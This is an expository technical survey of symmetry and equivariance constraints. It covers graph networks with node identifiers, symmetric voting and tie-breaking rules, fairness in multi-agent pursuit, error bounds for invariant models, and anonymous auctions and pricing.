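Random identifiers alone brought almost no benefit here, even though they make the task solvable in principle. The answers rarely changed when the identifiers did, so overfitting to the numbers is not the obvious explanation. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, concluded that the network had failed to use the identifiers on this task. With the penalty, the network did use them, but it still got more than a fifth of the nodes in denser graphs wrong; giving the same answer for every numbering does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

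### Invariance in every layer or only at the output

The same researchers proved three theorems about where a designer should require invariance to identifiers.

The central theorem is that networks in which every layer is invariant, meaning that its output doesn't change when the identifiers do, can compute exactly the same functions as networks without identifiers. The proof goes layer by layer. If the first layer's output is the same for all identifiers, an anonymous layer could have produced it. The second layer then receives only what it would receive in an anonymous network, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer. A network whose final output is invariant can therefore compute more than an anonymous one only if at least one hidden layer depends on the identifiers.

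Another theorem shows that such networks exist. Three layers are enough to answer the triangle question, and only the last one is invariant. The first layer combines the identifiers of each node's neighbours, the second compares the results for linked nodes, and the third returns yes if it finds a match. Renumbering the applicants changes the numbers inside the network but not the answer.

Message-passing networks therefore lose more expressive power when every layer must be anonymous than when only the output must be. If an employer only needs Ada's result not to depend on her number, removing the numbers from the whole computation leaves the network unable to answer the triangle question and brings no benefit in return.

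The remaining theorem shows that a function can be invariant on one set of graphs and not on another. The proof uses a function that returns some property of the links for every graph in the training set, but adds up the identifiers for any other graph. A large enough network can compute this function when the training set is finite. Such a network would pass every check on the training graphs, but its answers on new graphs would depend on the arbitrary identifiers.

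### How different the identifiers have to be

*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) examines which yes-or-no questions about a node a network can answer if it receives identifiers but its answer never depends on their values. The network answers yes if its output is positive and no otherwise. Which questions it can answer depends heavily on whether its functions are continuous.

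They prove that if a continuous network with sum aggregation says yes to a node in a triangle, it must also say yes to a node in a six-node ring. The reason is easiest to follow with numbers:

1. Suppose the network returns a positive number for Ada in a triangle with identifiers 1, 2 and 3.
2. Give the nodes of the ring the identifiers 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 in order. Every node now has the same identifier, and the same identifiers next to it, as its counterpart in the triangle. The network therefore returns the same positive number.
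3. Raise the second 1, 2 and 3 by a tiny amount. Since the network is continuous, a small enough change leaves the output positive.
4. All six identifiers are now different and the answer is yes. If the answer doesn't depend on the identifiers' values, it must be yes for every numbering of the ring.

The argument above qualifies the three-layer theorem. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues state that their construction, which compares identifiers using continuous functions, works for any set of unique identifiers. But by that argument, no fixed network of this kind can work when identifiers may be arbitrarily close together. Either the comparison must be exact, and therefore discontinuous, or the identifiers must differ by some minimum amount.

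With arbitrary functions, sum networks can answer the question about triangles and every other question that depends only on the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps from the node. Continuous networks can do the same if the identifiers are always at least some fixed distance apart, as whole numbers are.

Without a minimum distance, continuous networks still gain a little expressive power. Suppose Cleo is the only manager in Ada's triangle, while the ring has two managers, Cleo and Finn. The colouring test gives Ada the same colour in both pools. In each pool, one of her neighbours is a manager, and she can reach one manager in exactly two steps. In the triangle, Cleo is the manager in both cases, but in the ring the neighbour is Finn and the manager two steps away is Cleo. A network can return the distance between these two managers' identifiers, which is 0 in the triangle and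 positive in the ring.

The positive number may be tiny, however, if Finn's and Cleo's identifiers are close. Soeteman and colleagues show that identifiers add nothing to what a continuous network can express if it must return a positive number for yes and a negative one for no, and never 0. If it must instead return at least 1 for yes and at most 0 for no, a designer could replace all the identifiers with 0 without changing any answer.

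Larger graphs cause a related problem. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, study networks that give nodes random identifiers and whose sensitivity to small changes in those identifiers doesn't grow with the graph. Many common designs qualify, including those that average over neighbours. The researchers prove that rounding the identifiers to a limited set of values, or colours, barely changes such a network's average output, however large the graph. As the graph grows, more nodes share a colour.

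They then build two large graphs from many copies of the ring and the two triangles, linked so that the network can tell the large graphs apart only if it can tell every ring from its pair of triangles. With two colours, all six nodes of a ring get the same colour with probability 1/32, and the same is true of a pair of triangles, so both happen with probability 1/1,024. Among 10,000 rings and their pairs of triangles, the chance that this never happens is about 0.006%. So although random identifiers give universality at any fixed graph size, there are functions that no single network of this kind can approximate on graphs of every size.

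### Checking invariance at the output

A reviewer can confirm the guarantee for a network whose layers are all anonymous by checking that the identifiers never enter it. If only the output has to be invariant, the reviewer must show that the effects of the identifiers cancel for every graph and every numbering. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only some cases. For example, the ratio of 1.00 in the triangle experiment is a rounded average over sampled identifiers on particular graphs.

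No general procedure can replace the tests. Soeteman and colleagues prove that, for a class of networks that take the maximum over neighbours, no algorithm can correctly decide for every network whether its answers depend on the identifiers' values. They note that the same argument makes the problem undecidable for networks that sum over neighbours and use ReLU, a standard activation function.

A designer can still make a particular network easy to check. In 2024, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that any identifier-invariant function can be computed by checking only whether two nodes are the same node, without using the identifiers' values. They left open how to build this into an effective message-passing network. Nerem and colleagues point to an earlier design by Vignac and co-authors that comes close. It gives each node a list of zeros with a single 1 as its identifier and processes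 these lists equivariantly, so the result doesn't depend on which node received which identifier. The architecture guarantees this even though the hidden layers use the identifiers, but each list needs an entry for every node, so a thousand applicants require a million entries.

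## Can a symmetric system give identical parties different roles?

A deterministic equivariant system cannot give different roles to parties that are interchangeable in its input. If Ben and Cleo both have 5 points, it has to offer the job to both of them or to neither. This limit comes from symmetry itself, so a more expressive network doesn't remove it, unlike the graph networks' trouble with triangles, which came from their architecture. An employer who can hire only one of them, or a team that needs to divide its work, has to find a difference between the parties or add one.

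### Why identical inputs lead to equal outputs

In the hiring example, applicants with the same points had to get equal scores. Similarly, any equivariant function f gives equal outputs to parties with identical inputs. To prove this, let s be the reordering that swaps two such parties. The swap leaves the input x unchanged, so f(s·x) = f(x). Equivariance means that f(s·x) = s·f(x), so s·f(x) = f(x). Swapping the two parties' outputs therefore changes nothing, which means the outputs are equal.

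The argument also works for reorderings that move more than two parties. Suppose the six applicants in the ring all have 5 points, and the employer wants to pick one as coordinator. Swapping only Ada and Ben would change who has worked with whom, but moving everyone one place around the ring leaves all the links as they were. Every equivariant network therefore gives all six the same score. In *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, Xie and Smidt (2024) state the general rule that the output of an equivariant function has at least as much symmetry as its input.

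Their simplest example shows that a symmetric answer can be worse than either of the asymmetric ones. The curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1 has two lowest points, at −1 and 1. Because reflecting the curve across x = 0 leaves it unchanged, a network that is equivariant under reflection must return 0, the only number equal to its own negative, when used to find a lowest point. But the curve has a local peak at 0.

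### The same obstacle in voting

A voting rule is anonymous if it ignores who cast which ballot, and neutral if renaming the options renames the winner in the same way. It is resolute if it always picks exactly one winner. No rule can have all three properties for every number of voters and options.

Suppose one voter prefers tea to coffee, another prefers coffee to tea, and the rule picks tea. If we swap "tea" and "coffee" on both ballots, neutrality requires coffee to win. But the new ballots are the old ones with the voters swapped, so anonymity requires tea to win. The same contradiction follows if the rule picks coffee at the start.

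Adding a third voter doesn't necessarily help. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the standard cyclic example:

- voter 1 ranks A above B above C
- voter 2 ranks B above C above A
- voter 3 ranks C above A above B

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three ballots in a different order. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike would have to pick the same winner as before, because the ballots are the same, and also pick the option the winner was renamed to. A single winner can't satisfy both requirements, because the renaming changes every option.

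### Moulin's conditions, with and without efficiency

The economist Hervé Moulin showed that a rule with all three properties exists unless the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, as reported in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022). The divisors in the sum must be greater than 1 and can be repeated.

An example with six voters and five options shows how such sums can prevent any option from winning. Since 5 = 2 + 3, we can rename the options in a cycle of two and a cycle of three. Applying this renaming repeatedly to one ballot gives six different ballots, including the original, before they repeat. If each voter casts a different one, the renaming leaves the set of ballots unchanged but moves every option, so no option can win.

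A different condition applies if the rule must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that it never picks an option when there is another that every voter prefers. According to *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015), an efficient rule with the three properties exists only if gcd(n, m!) = 1, where n is the number of voters and m is the number of options. This means that no whole number from 2 to m divides n.

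| Voters | Options | Anonymous, neutral, resolute rule | Same, and Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 3 | Possible | Impossible |
| 5 | 3 | Possible | Possible |
| 6 | 5 | Impossible | Impossible |

The third row shows that the two conditions differ. With two voters and three options, a rule can pick the voters' shared favourite if they have one, and otherwise the only option that neither voter put first. This rule is anonymous, neutral and resolute. But if one voter ranks A above B above C and the other ranks B above A above C, it picks C, which both voters put last. Any rule with these three properties must pick C here, because the two rankings together are symmetric between A and B.

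*Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) proves that a rule that has to rank all the options, instead of naming one winner, faces the stricter condition even when efficiency isn't required. In the last example, C could win, but no symmetric rule could rank A above B or B above A.

Large elections rarely run into the problem. In Xia's 2020 analysis, an adversary chooses the voters' underlying preferences, and independent noise is then added to each vote. For many common voting rules, breaking ties with a fixed order of the options violates anonymity or neutrality with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. The probability falls much faster, as 1/n⁶ with four options, if ties are broken with the most common ranking on the ballots and an arbitrary choice is made only when no single ranking is most common.

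### What a tie-breaking rule has to add

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) extends the argument from elections to tournaments, networks and other rankings. In this theory, a rule takes standings that contain ties, along with further data such as match results. Feys proves that no rule can treat the players alike and always return a ranking without ties if even one possible input is symmetric, meaning that some relabelling moves a player but leaves the standings and the data unchanged.

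Suppose team a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a, all by the same margin, and the three have identical results against everyone else. Relabelling a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the record unchanged. If the rule ranks a above b, it must also rank b above c and c above a, which puts a above itself. Ranking b above a leads to the same contradiction.

The rule can still separate two players if no such relabelling moves one to the other's place. Feys proves that exactly one grouping makes every distinction the data support and no others. It puts two players in the same group when some symmetry of the input moves one to the other's place. A complete ranking that keeps each group together also needs an order for the groups and an order within each group. An anonymous rule can order the groups, because no symmetry moves a player from one group to another, but the order within a group has to come from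 outside the data.

Feys argues that the impossibility applies in almost every realistic setting and that choosing convenient numbers of voters and options cannot avoid it. Whether this is true depends on which inputs are allowed. His main symmetric example for voting is the three-voter cycle, and his general argument also uses an election with no votes. If exactly five voters each rank three options without ties, neither case can arise and no other set of ballots is symmetric, which is why a rule is possible in the fourth row of the table.

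### Pursuit teams that share one policy

Grupen and colleagues studied this conflict in teams that need a division of labour. Three simulated pursuers chase one evader. At every step, each pursuer chooses a heading and moves at its top speed. The evader follows a fixed formula rather than learning. The formula steers it away from the pursuers, giving more weight to the nearer ones. The team receives 50 points for a capture and loses 0.1 for each step without one.

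The evader's speed is always 1. The researchers lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training episodes, then tested the policies at fixed speeds. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it without help, but slower pursuers need to cooperate.

When the pursuers shared the reward and had no fairness constraint, they learned to specialise. Two of them herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The researchers call this unfair because one pursuer gets most of the credit for captures. They record each result as a list with one entry per pursuer, so that (0, 0, 1) means the third made the capture. A team is exactly fair if the mutual information between these results R and the pursuers' identities Z is zero, written I(R; Z) = 0. Knowing the pursuers' identities then doesn't help predict which of them will make a capture. If one pursuer made 80%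 of the captures and the others 10% each, the mutual information would be about 0.66 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58.

Their method, Fairness through Equivariance or Fair-E, gives all pursuers the same weights. The proof that this is exactly fair assumes that the pursuers are identical in everything that affects performance, such as top speed, and that their starting positions are exchangeable. It has three steps:

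1. Because the policy is equivariant, swapping two pursuers' positions swaps their headings.
2. The swapped start is as likely as the original one, and identical pursuers move in the same way. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps shows that any chase is exactly as likely as its swapped version.
3. Every chase in which pursuer 1 makes the capture therefore has an equally likely counterpart in which pursuer 2 makes it. Across all chases, each pursuer has the same chance.

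The proof is not careful enough about two conditions. Identical weights don't ensure its first step unless each network's input shows which position is its own and its output doesn't depend on the order in which its teammates are listed. The policy also must not receive the identity numbers. If the holder of number 1 always made the capture, the team would satisfy the paper's final equation, because swapping the numbers would swap the rewards, but it would be as unfair as possible.

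### What happened as the pursuers slowed down

The researchers ran 100 test chases for each of five training runs. They plotted the capture rates without giving the exact figures, but described where each method begins to fail.

| Method | Who makes the captures | Capture success |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, no constraint | Mostly one pursuer | Holds up to half the evader's speed |
| Separate rewards | Less even between speeds 0.9 and 0.6 | Falls quickly at speed 1 and below |
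| Every pursuer runs straight at the evader | Evenly spread | Very low |
| Fair-E | Much more evenly spread | Falls steeply below speed 0.9 |
| Fair-ER, moderate penalty | Slightly less even than Fair-E | Holds until about speed 0.7 |

Fair-ER, the softer version, replaces the shared weights with a penalty of λ(1 − cos(difference in heading)) for each pair of pursuers. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, it recovered much of the lost performance with a small loss of fairness. With λ = 1, it did worse than Fair-E. Fairness reduced performance little or not at all for teams with a speed of at least 0.8, but the loss grew quickly below that speed.

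A team can have a low unfairness score without sharing success. If the pursuers never catch the evader, the result is always (0, 0, 0), which carries no information about any pursuer's identity, so the team counts as exactly fair. Below a speed of 0.9, even the unconstrained pursuers scored as reasonably even. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to shared failure, but that is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same method kept its capture rate at much lower speeds. The fairness score is informative only alongside the capture rate.

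### Does symmetry prevent role assignment?

Equivariance forces two pursuers to choose the same heading only if swapping them leaves the situation unchanged, so pursuers in different places can choose different headings. Grupen and colleagues attribute Fair-E's losses to a stronger constraint, that every pursuer must act alike, π₁(s) = π₂(s), whereas specialisation needs different actions.

Xu and colleagues show that any equivariant policy can take the form g(x, xᵢ), where xᵢ is what agent i observes and x is the collection of everyone's observations. For example, the nearest pursuer could chase the evader while the other two cut off its escape. This policy is equivariant because swapping two pursuers' positions also swaps their roles. It is also exactly fair by Grupen and colleagues' own theorem, because with exchangeable starting positions each pursuer is equally likely to get each role.

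The straight-line chasers in the paper's experiment are another counterexample. The paper describes them as equivariant, but two chasers on opposite sides of the evader run in opposite directions. Fair-ER would give that pair the largest possible penalty. The penalty therefore discourages differences that equivariance allows, which may be why Fair-ER at its strongest setting did worse than Fair-E.

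Other experiments suggest that symmetric networks can learn to divide up work. In the Spread task, there are as many landmarks as agents, and the agents have to cover them all without colliding, so each must choose a different one. Xu and colleagues compared an equivariant network with an ordinary one, both of which received all the agents' observations. The ordinary network could have assigned landmarks by agent number, yet the equivariant one earned more reward with four, five and eight agents. Their method also did well in a simulated warehouse and in combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II, but they didn't test it on pursuit.

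A symmetric system can therefore choose a catcher by position, but it cannot make one pursuer the permanent catcher because of its number. Roles based on position may be harder to learn. When two pursuers are almost equally close to the evader, a small movement can exchange their roles, but a policy that varies smoothly will send them in nearly the same direction if they are in nearly the same place. That could explain some of the lost captures. To test this, researchers would need to run the pursuit game with an equivariant network that clearly separates each pursuer's own position from its teammates' positions.

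### Lotteries and random inputs

Position cannot help when the inputs are identical, as with Ben and Cleo. The simplest remedy is to let the system choose at random, so that symmetry applies to the probabilities of its outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. The proof at the start of the section then shows that Ben and Cleo must have equal chances, but one of them can still get the job.

Teams need to draw lots together to assign roles reliably. Suppose three pursuers in identical situations each decide independently to be the catcher with probability 1/3. The chance that exactly one does so is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9, so more often than not the team has no catcher or more than one. If the team instead picks the catcher with a single shared draw, it always has exactly one.

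Xie and Smidt make the shared draw part of the network's input. Their method picks an object at random from a "symmetry-breaking set" and feeds it to an equivariant network along with the data. For the three pursuers, the object could be the tickets 1, 2 and 3 in a random order. The set contains all six orders, so each pursuer is equally likely to get each ticket, and any reordering of the pursuers changes who holds which ticket. The network remains equivariant because swapping two pursuers' data and tickets together also swaps their roles. It can also use the tickets to plan the whole team's actions, which would be impossible if the coin toss came after the network had finished.

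The method assumes that the system can detect when its input is symmetric. An employer could avoid the need for detection by giving every applicant a ticket every time, but the network might then let the tickets influence cases that have no tie, as graph networks do with random node identifiers. A designer can prevent this by using the tickets only to choose among applicants with equal scores.

### Relaxed equivariance

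Researchers use the term "relaxed equivariance" for two different ideas. One is to start with tied weights and let training loosen them where that fits the data better. This suits cases where the world is asymmetric, for example if the last applicant on the list tends to be better. Xie and Smidt point out that it fails when the data are symmetric. If tied applicants have won equally often from every slot, training does not teach the network to favour any slot, so it still returns a tie. Loosening the weights also gives up the structural guarantee for every input, including those without ties.

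Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) proposed the other idea, which relaxes the condition only where the input has symmetries of its own. When applicants have different points, reordering them must still reorder the result in the same way. When Ben and Cleo have equal points, the network may give the job to either. This permits a single winner but doesn't require a random choice, so a network could always choose whichever of them is listed first and still meet the relaxed condition. Xie and Smidt object that the method provides no way to sample all the valid outcomes, so the employer would have to add any lottery between Ben and Cleo.

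### Identity codes and role labels

Some recent systems give each agent a code. In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to control teams of two to four robot arms. Each arm's camera views carry an identity code, and the codes are all equally far apart, so they imply no order. During training, the researchers assigned the codes at random and shuffled the arms. A separate label gives each arm's role, such as holding the camera or presenting the meat to it.

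They tested each variant on 100 episodes per task. The table gives the success rates.

| Identity code | Place Food | Lift Barrier | Camera Alignment | Take Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced, assigned at random in training | 78% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Equally spaced, fixed assignment | 43% | 84% | 99% | 95% |
| Learned code for each slot | 22% | 91% | 99% | 96% |

Keeping the codes fixed did not improve the results on any task, though the choice of code made little difference on two of them. A system can therefore tell its agents apart without assigning each one a permanent number.

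The role labels mattered more. When all arms had the same label, success fell from 100% to 8% on Camera Alignment and from 78% to 0% on Place Food. Two arms with the same job could share a label without any loss. When all the arms shared one in Camera Alignment, they lifted the camera in 74 of the 100 episodes but the meat in only 8. The arms had different positions and views, so symmetry didn't force them to act alike. The network could have computed a division of labour but failed to learn one. This makes Grupen and colleagues' practical concern more plausible, even though their mathematical explanation is too strong.

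In this system, people assign the roles, and the codes only keep the arms distinct. The study didn't measure fairness between arms. The network's structure doesn't exactly guarantee it either, because one part of the input still depends on the order in which the arms appear.

### Equal chances before, equal results after

A lottery gives Ben and Cleo equal chances, but only one of them gets the job. Equal results require leaving the tie unbroken, which means the employer has to split the job, create a second one or hire neither.

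| How the employer chooses | Equal chances before the choice | Equal results after it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tie in place | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the first on a list ordered by arrival | No | No |
| Takes the first on a randomly ordered list | Yes | No |
| Draws lots, or gives the network random tickets | Yes | No |

Fair-E's theorem guarantees equal credit only on average over all possible starting positions. In any successful chase with a single catcher, that pursuer gets all the credit. Over many chases, the pursuers' shares of the captures tend to even out, but they aren't guaranteed to become exactly equal. If three pursuers have equal chances in 99 independent chases, the expected number of captures is 33 each, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. Taking turns would give each pursuer exactly 33, provided that the chosen one always succeeds. This requires a record of past captures,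 which gives the system a legitimate way to distinguish otherwise identical agents, although it still needs a random draw in the first round.

Grupen and colleagues note that in the unconstrained team, the choice of catcher emerges during training. If the three networks' initial weights are drawn at random in the same way, then before training each pursuer has a one in three chance of becoming the catcher. After training, the same pursuer makes most of the captures across chases. The unconstrained team therefore gives the pursuers equal chances only once, before training, while Fair-E gives them equal chances at the start of every chase.

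## How large is the error when the right answer depends on the hidden label?

When a network ignores a label that affects the right answer, its smallest possible error depends on how far apart the right answers are for different labels and how often each version of the input occurs. This error can be zero even when the label strongly affects the answer, provided the other inputs reveal the label.

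### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Suppose a network that reads digits always gives an image the same answer when the image is turned upside down. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, use this task to illustrate three types of equivariance:

- It is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 upside down, so the network loses nothing.
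- It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. Both digits occur in the data and need different answers, but the network must give them the same one.
- It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 never occurs in the data. The network can give it any answer without making a mistake.

Ignoring the order of a list of applicants can fall under any of these types. It is correct if the order is random, and incorrect if late applicants tend to be better. If the list always follows the order of arrival and every application is dated, the constraint is extrinsic, because a reordered list never occurs. An equivariant network can then work out the original order from the dates.

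### The minimum error rate in classification

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the majority label, which is right for the largest share of the orbit's probability. Wang and colleagues proved that the classifier's error rate is at least the total probability of inputs whose right label differs from the majority label of their orbit. A flexible enough network can reach this minimum.

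For example, suppose 12% of the images are 6s, 8% are 9s, and the other digits cause no conflict. The error rate is then at least 8%. The network can reach that minimum only by labeling every 6 and every 9 as a 6, so all its errors are on 9s, the rarer digit.

The researchers tested the bound with a network that ignores quarter turns and mirror reflections. On printed digits, where 6s and 9s each make up about a tenth of the images, the bound limits accuracy to 90%. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network, and recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s. The researchers suspect it exceeded the bound because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. If so, the theorem still holds, but the symmetry was partly extrinsic.

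A network may fail to signal the problem, which it could do by reporting 50% confidence whenever the input is a 6 or a 9. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, found that a mismatch between the network's symmetry and the data's can also make the network's stated confidence less reliable.

### Extrinsic equivariance can help or hurt

An extrinsic symmetry doesn't force any errors, but it can still affect what a network learns. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict from two pictures of three toy ducks how far the ducks had turned, in steps of 45 degrees. When the camera looked down at an angle, turning the picture was not the same as turning the ducks, so the symmetry was extrinsic. The equivariant network still did better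 than an ordinary one, especially with few training examples.

The researchers then made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the direction of the correct turn whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. This didn't change the answer for turns of 0 and 180 degrees, which made up a quarter of the cases. In the other three quarters, half of each orbit had the opposite answer, so the equivariant network's accuracy could be at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. It reached this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

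A robot experiment in the 2023 paper shows that extrinsic equivariance can also hurt performance. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, using a policy that treats mirrored scenes as mirror images. The researchers marked the two sides with different shades of grey, which in principle gave the policy enough information to tell left from right. The policy succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. An employer whose network has to infer the order of arrival from dates could face the same difficulty.

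### The minimum squared error

For a numerical target, the best single answer for an orbit is the average of the right answers, weighted by how often each input occurs. The squared error that remains is their variance. Wang and colleagues state the bound for a target f and an invariant network as

squared error ≥ Σ P(orbit) × Var(f within the orbit), summed over all orbits.

Suppose the employer wants to know how many points the first applicant on the list has. Ada has 4 points, Ben has 6 and Cleo has 5. All six orders are equally likely, so the right answer is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6. An invariant network does best by always returning 5, which gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, or 2/3 on average.

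For equivariant networks, we first put the scores back in a fixed order of applicants. Suppose each applicant's right score is their own points, plus 1 if they come last. Ada has 4 points and comes last in a third of the orders, so her right score is 4 with probability 2/3 and 5 with probability 1/3. The best an equivariant network can do is add 1/3 to everyone's points. The variance is 2/9 for each applicant, or 2/3 for all three together.

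Both bounds assume that the network can compute any function with the required symmetry and that the data don't change after training.

### The cost of hiding a binary attribute

A model that cannot see a binary attribute a is invariant under flipping a, so the same bound applies. Each orbit is a pair of records, (x, 0) and (x, 1), where x is a person's other features.

People with the same x and a may still have different outcomes, so let m(x, a) be their expected outcome. Even a model that sees both x and a cannot predict the remaining variation. A model that sees only x has the same unpredictable variation, plus the error from using one prediction for both groups. If π(x) is the share of people with features x who have a = 1, the extra squared error of the best blind model is

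E[π(x)(1 − π(x))(m(x, 1) − m(x, 0))²].

This is the variance of the expected outcome across the groups among people with the same features, averaged over everyone.

Suppose that for some x the expected outcome is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, so the squared gap is 0.16. If the people with this x are split equally between the groups, the extra error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.04. If 80% of them are in group 0, it falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.0256.

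| | Equal groups | 80% in group 0, 20% in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction without the attribute | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Extra squared error for group 0 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| Extra squared error for group 1 | 0.04 | 0.1024 |
| Average extra squared error | 0.04 | 0.0256 |

In the uneven case, the average error is smaller, but the minority's error is more than twice as large as before. The best single prediction is close to the majority's expected outcome, so most of the error falls on the minority.

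The extra error depends on each group's share among people with the same other features x, not its share of the whole population. If 99% of the people with some x belong to one group, the extra error is only about 0.0016, because the attribute can almost be inferred from x. So a small loss from blinding may mean that the attribute has little effect on the outcome, or that the other features are good proxies for the attribute.

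The added error is different if the model has to predict yes or no. With equal groups and expected outcomes of 0.2 and 0.6, a model that uses the attribute predicts no for group 0 and yes for group 1, and is wrong 30% of the time. A blind model predicts no for everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. If the expected outcomes were 0.2 and 0.4, both models would predict no for everyone, so blinding would not change the error rate.

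All these figures treat recorded outcomes as the right answers. If past discrimination shaped the records, some of the extra "error" may be desirable.

### Auctions with interchangeable bidders

Ignoring the numbers that label bidders can make an auction network perform much worse or no worse, depending on whether the bidders differ in ways the seller knows about. Researchers judge an auction network by its revenue and its regret, which is how much a bidder could gain by misreporting what the items are worth to them.

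If the bidders' values are exchangeable, requiring an auction to be symmetric does not make it worse. Qin, He and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* by averaging an auction over every order of the bidders. Expected revenue stays the same because all the orders are equally likely. Expected regret cannot rise because a bidder has to choose one false bid for all the orders instead of the best one for each.

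They tested this with five bidders and one item, drawing the values uniformly between 0 and 1:

| | Revenue | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical optimum | 0.672 | 0 |
| Ordinary network | 0.658 | 0.000159 |
| Same network, averaged after training | 0.658 | 0.000065 |
| Network with averaging built in during training | 0.677 | 0.000132 |

The last network's revenue is above the optimum for truthful bidding, which is possible because its regret is not exactly zero. The theorem compares an auction with its own average, so it doesn't guarantee that a separately trained equivariant network will have lower regret. With two bidders and two items, a network with shared weights had a regret of 0.0010, compared with 0.0007 for the ordinary network, at almost the same revenue.

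An ordinary network can also lose revenue because its output depends on the order of the bids. When Rahme and colleagues trained one for an auction with four bidders and five items, reordering the same bids typically changed its revenue by 3.8% to 15% of the estimated optimum. In a similar test with ten items, six bidders who agreed on the worst order for the seller could reduce revenue by more than 8%. An equivariant network rules out this kind of manipulation.

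### Auctions with bidders who differ

Suppose a seller knows that one bidder values a digital product at $2 and another at $1. The seller can earn $3 by charging each bidder their full value, but at most $2 by charging both the same price, either by selling to both at $1 or to one at $2.

*The Value of Knowing Your Enemy* (Tzamos and Wilkens, 2014) describes a symmetric auction that still earns $3. It offers each bidder a price of $2 if the other bids $1, and $1 if the other bids $2. Neither bidder can change their own price by lying, and swapping the bids swaps the results. The auction doesn't need names because each bid reveals who the other bidder is.

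In general, the best anonymous auction for digital goods sets each bidder's price by using the other bids to infer who that bidder is likely to be. Anonymity loses no revenue if the bidders' possible values don't overlap or if all the bidders have the same distribution of values. It loses revenue when bidders differ but are easy to confuse. In the worst case, the best auction can earn more than any anonymous one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of bidders.

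These results require truthful bidding to be the best strategy whatever the others do. If each bidder's strategy only has to be best on average, given how the others behave, anonymity may restrict the seller even less. *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* (Deb and Pai, 2017) found that for a single item, a symmetric sealed-bid auction puts "virtually no restriction" on a seller's ability to discriminate.

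### How much a single price can lose

Sellers often use a simpler anonymous rule, posting one price for everyone. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing*, proved that for one item, the best auction earns at most about 2.62 times as much as the best single price. The best single price therefore always earns at least about 38% of the optimum, and some markets come arbitrarily close to this limit.

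The theorem assumes that bidders' values are independent and that their distributions are regular. Regularity, a standard condition, means that each increase in the chance of a sale adds less revenue than the one before. Without regularity, the ratio can be as large as the number of bidders.

Not all of this loss comes from anonymity. When all the bidders have the same regular distribution, the best auction is anonymous, but a single price can still lose by a factor of up to about 1.58, according to *Optimal Pricing For MHR and λ-Regular Distributions* (2018). But the worst-case ratio is also 2.62 when a single price is compared with personalised prices instead of the best auction.

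The loss can be larger when there are more units to sell. *Anonymous Pricing in Large Markets* (Jin and Li, 2026) gives an example with k units and k buyers, whose values for a unit are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Any single price earns at most 1, while a separate price for each buyer earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k in total, which is about 2.9 for ten buyers and 7.5 for a thousand. But when no buyer accounts for more than a tiny share of the optimal revenue, the worst-case ratio of optimal revenue to single-price revenue is at most 2.47, and it approaches 2 as the number of units grows.

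Similar limits apply to advertising, where automated bidders often maximise the value they acquire subject to a minimum return on spending. *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders* (Jiang and Skoulakis, 2026) proved that when a market mixes these bidders with ordinary ones, offering everyone the same price still earns at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the optimal revenue.

All these ratios are worst cases, and many markets lose far less. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and another's is uniform between 0 and 2. The table compares the best version of each rule for selling one item to these two bidders.

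| Rule | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Best possible auction | 0.646 |
| Separate prices, offered to the stronger bidder first | 0.633 |
| Highest bidder wins and pays the second bid or a common minimum, whichever is higher | 0.557 |
| One price for both bidders | 0.544 |

The single price loses about 16% of the optimal revenue, compared with 62% in the worst case.

### Estimating the loss before choosing an architecture

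A seller who knows the distributions of bidders' values can calculate the loss directly, as in the last table. Other designers have to estimate the loss from data. Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their bounds is the need to know how often each input occurs.

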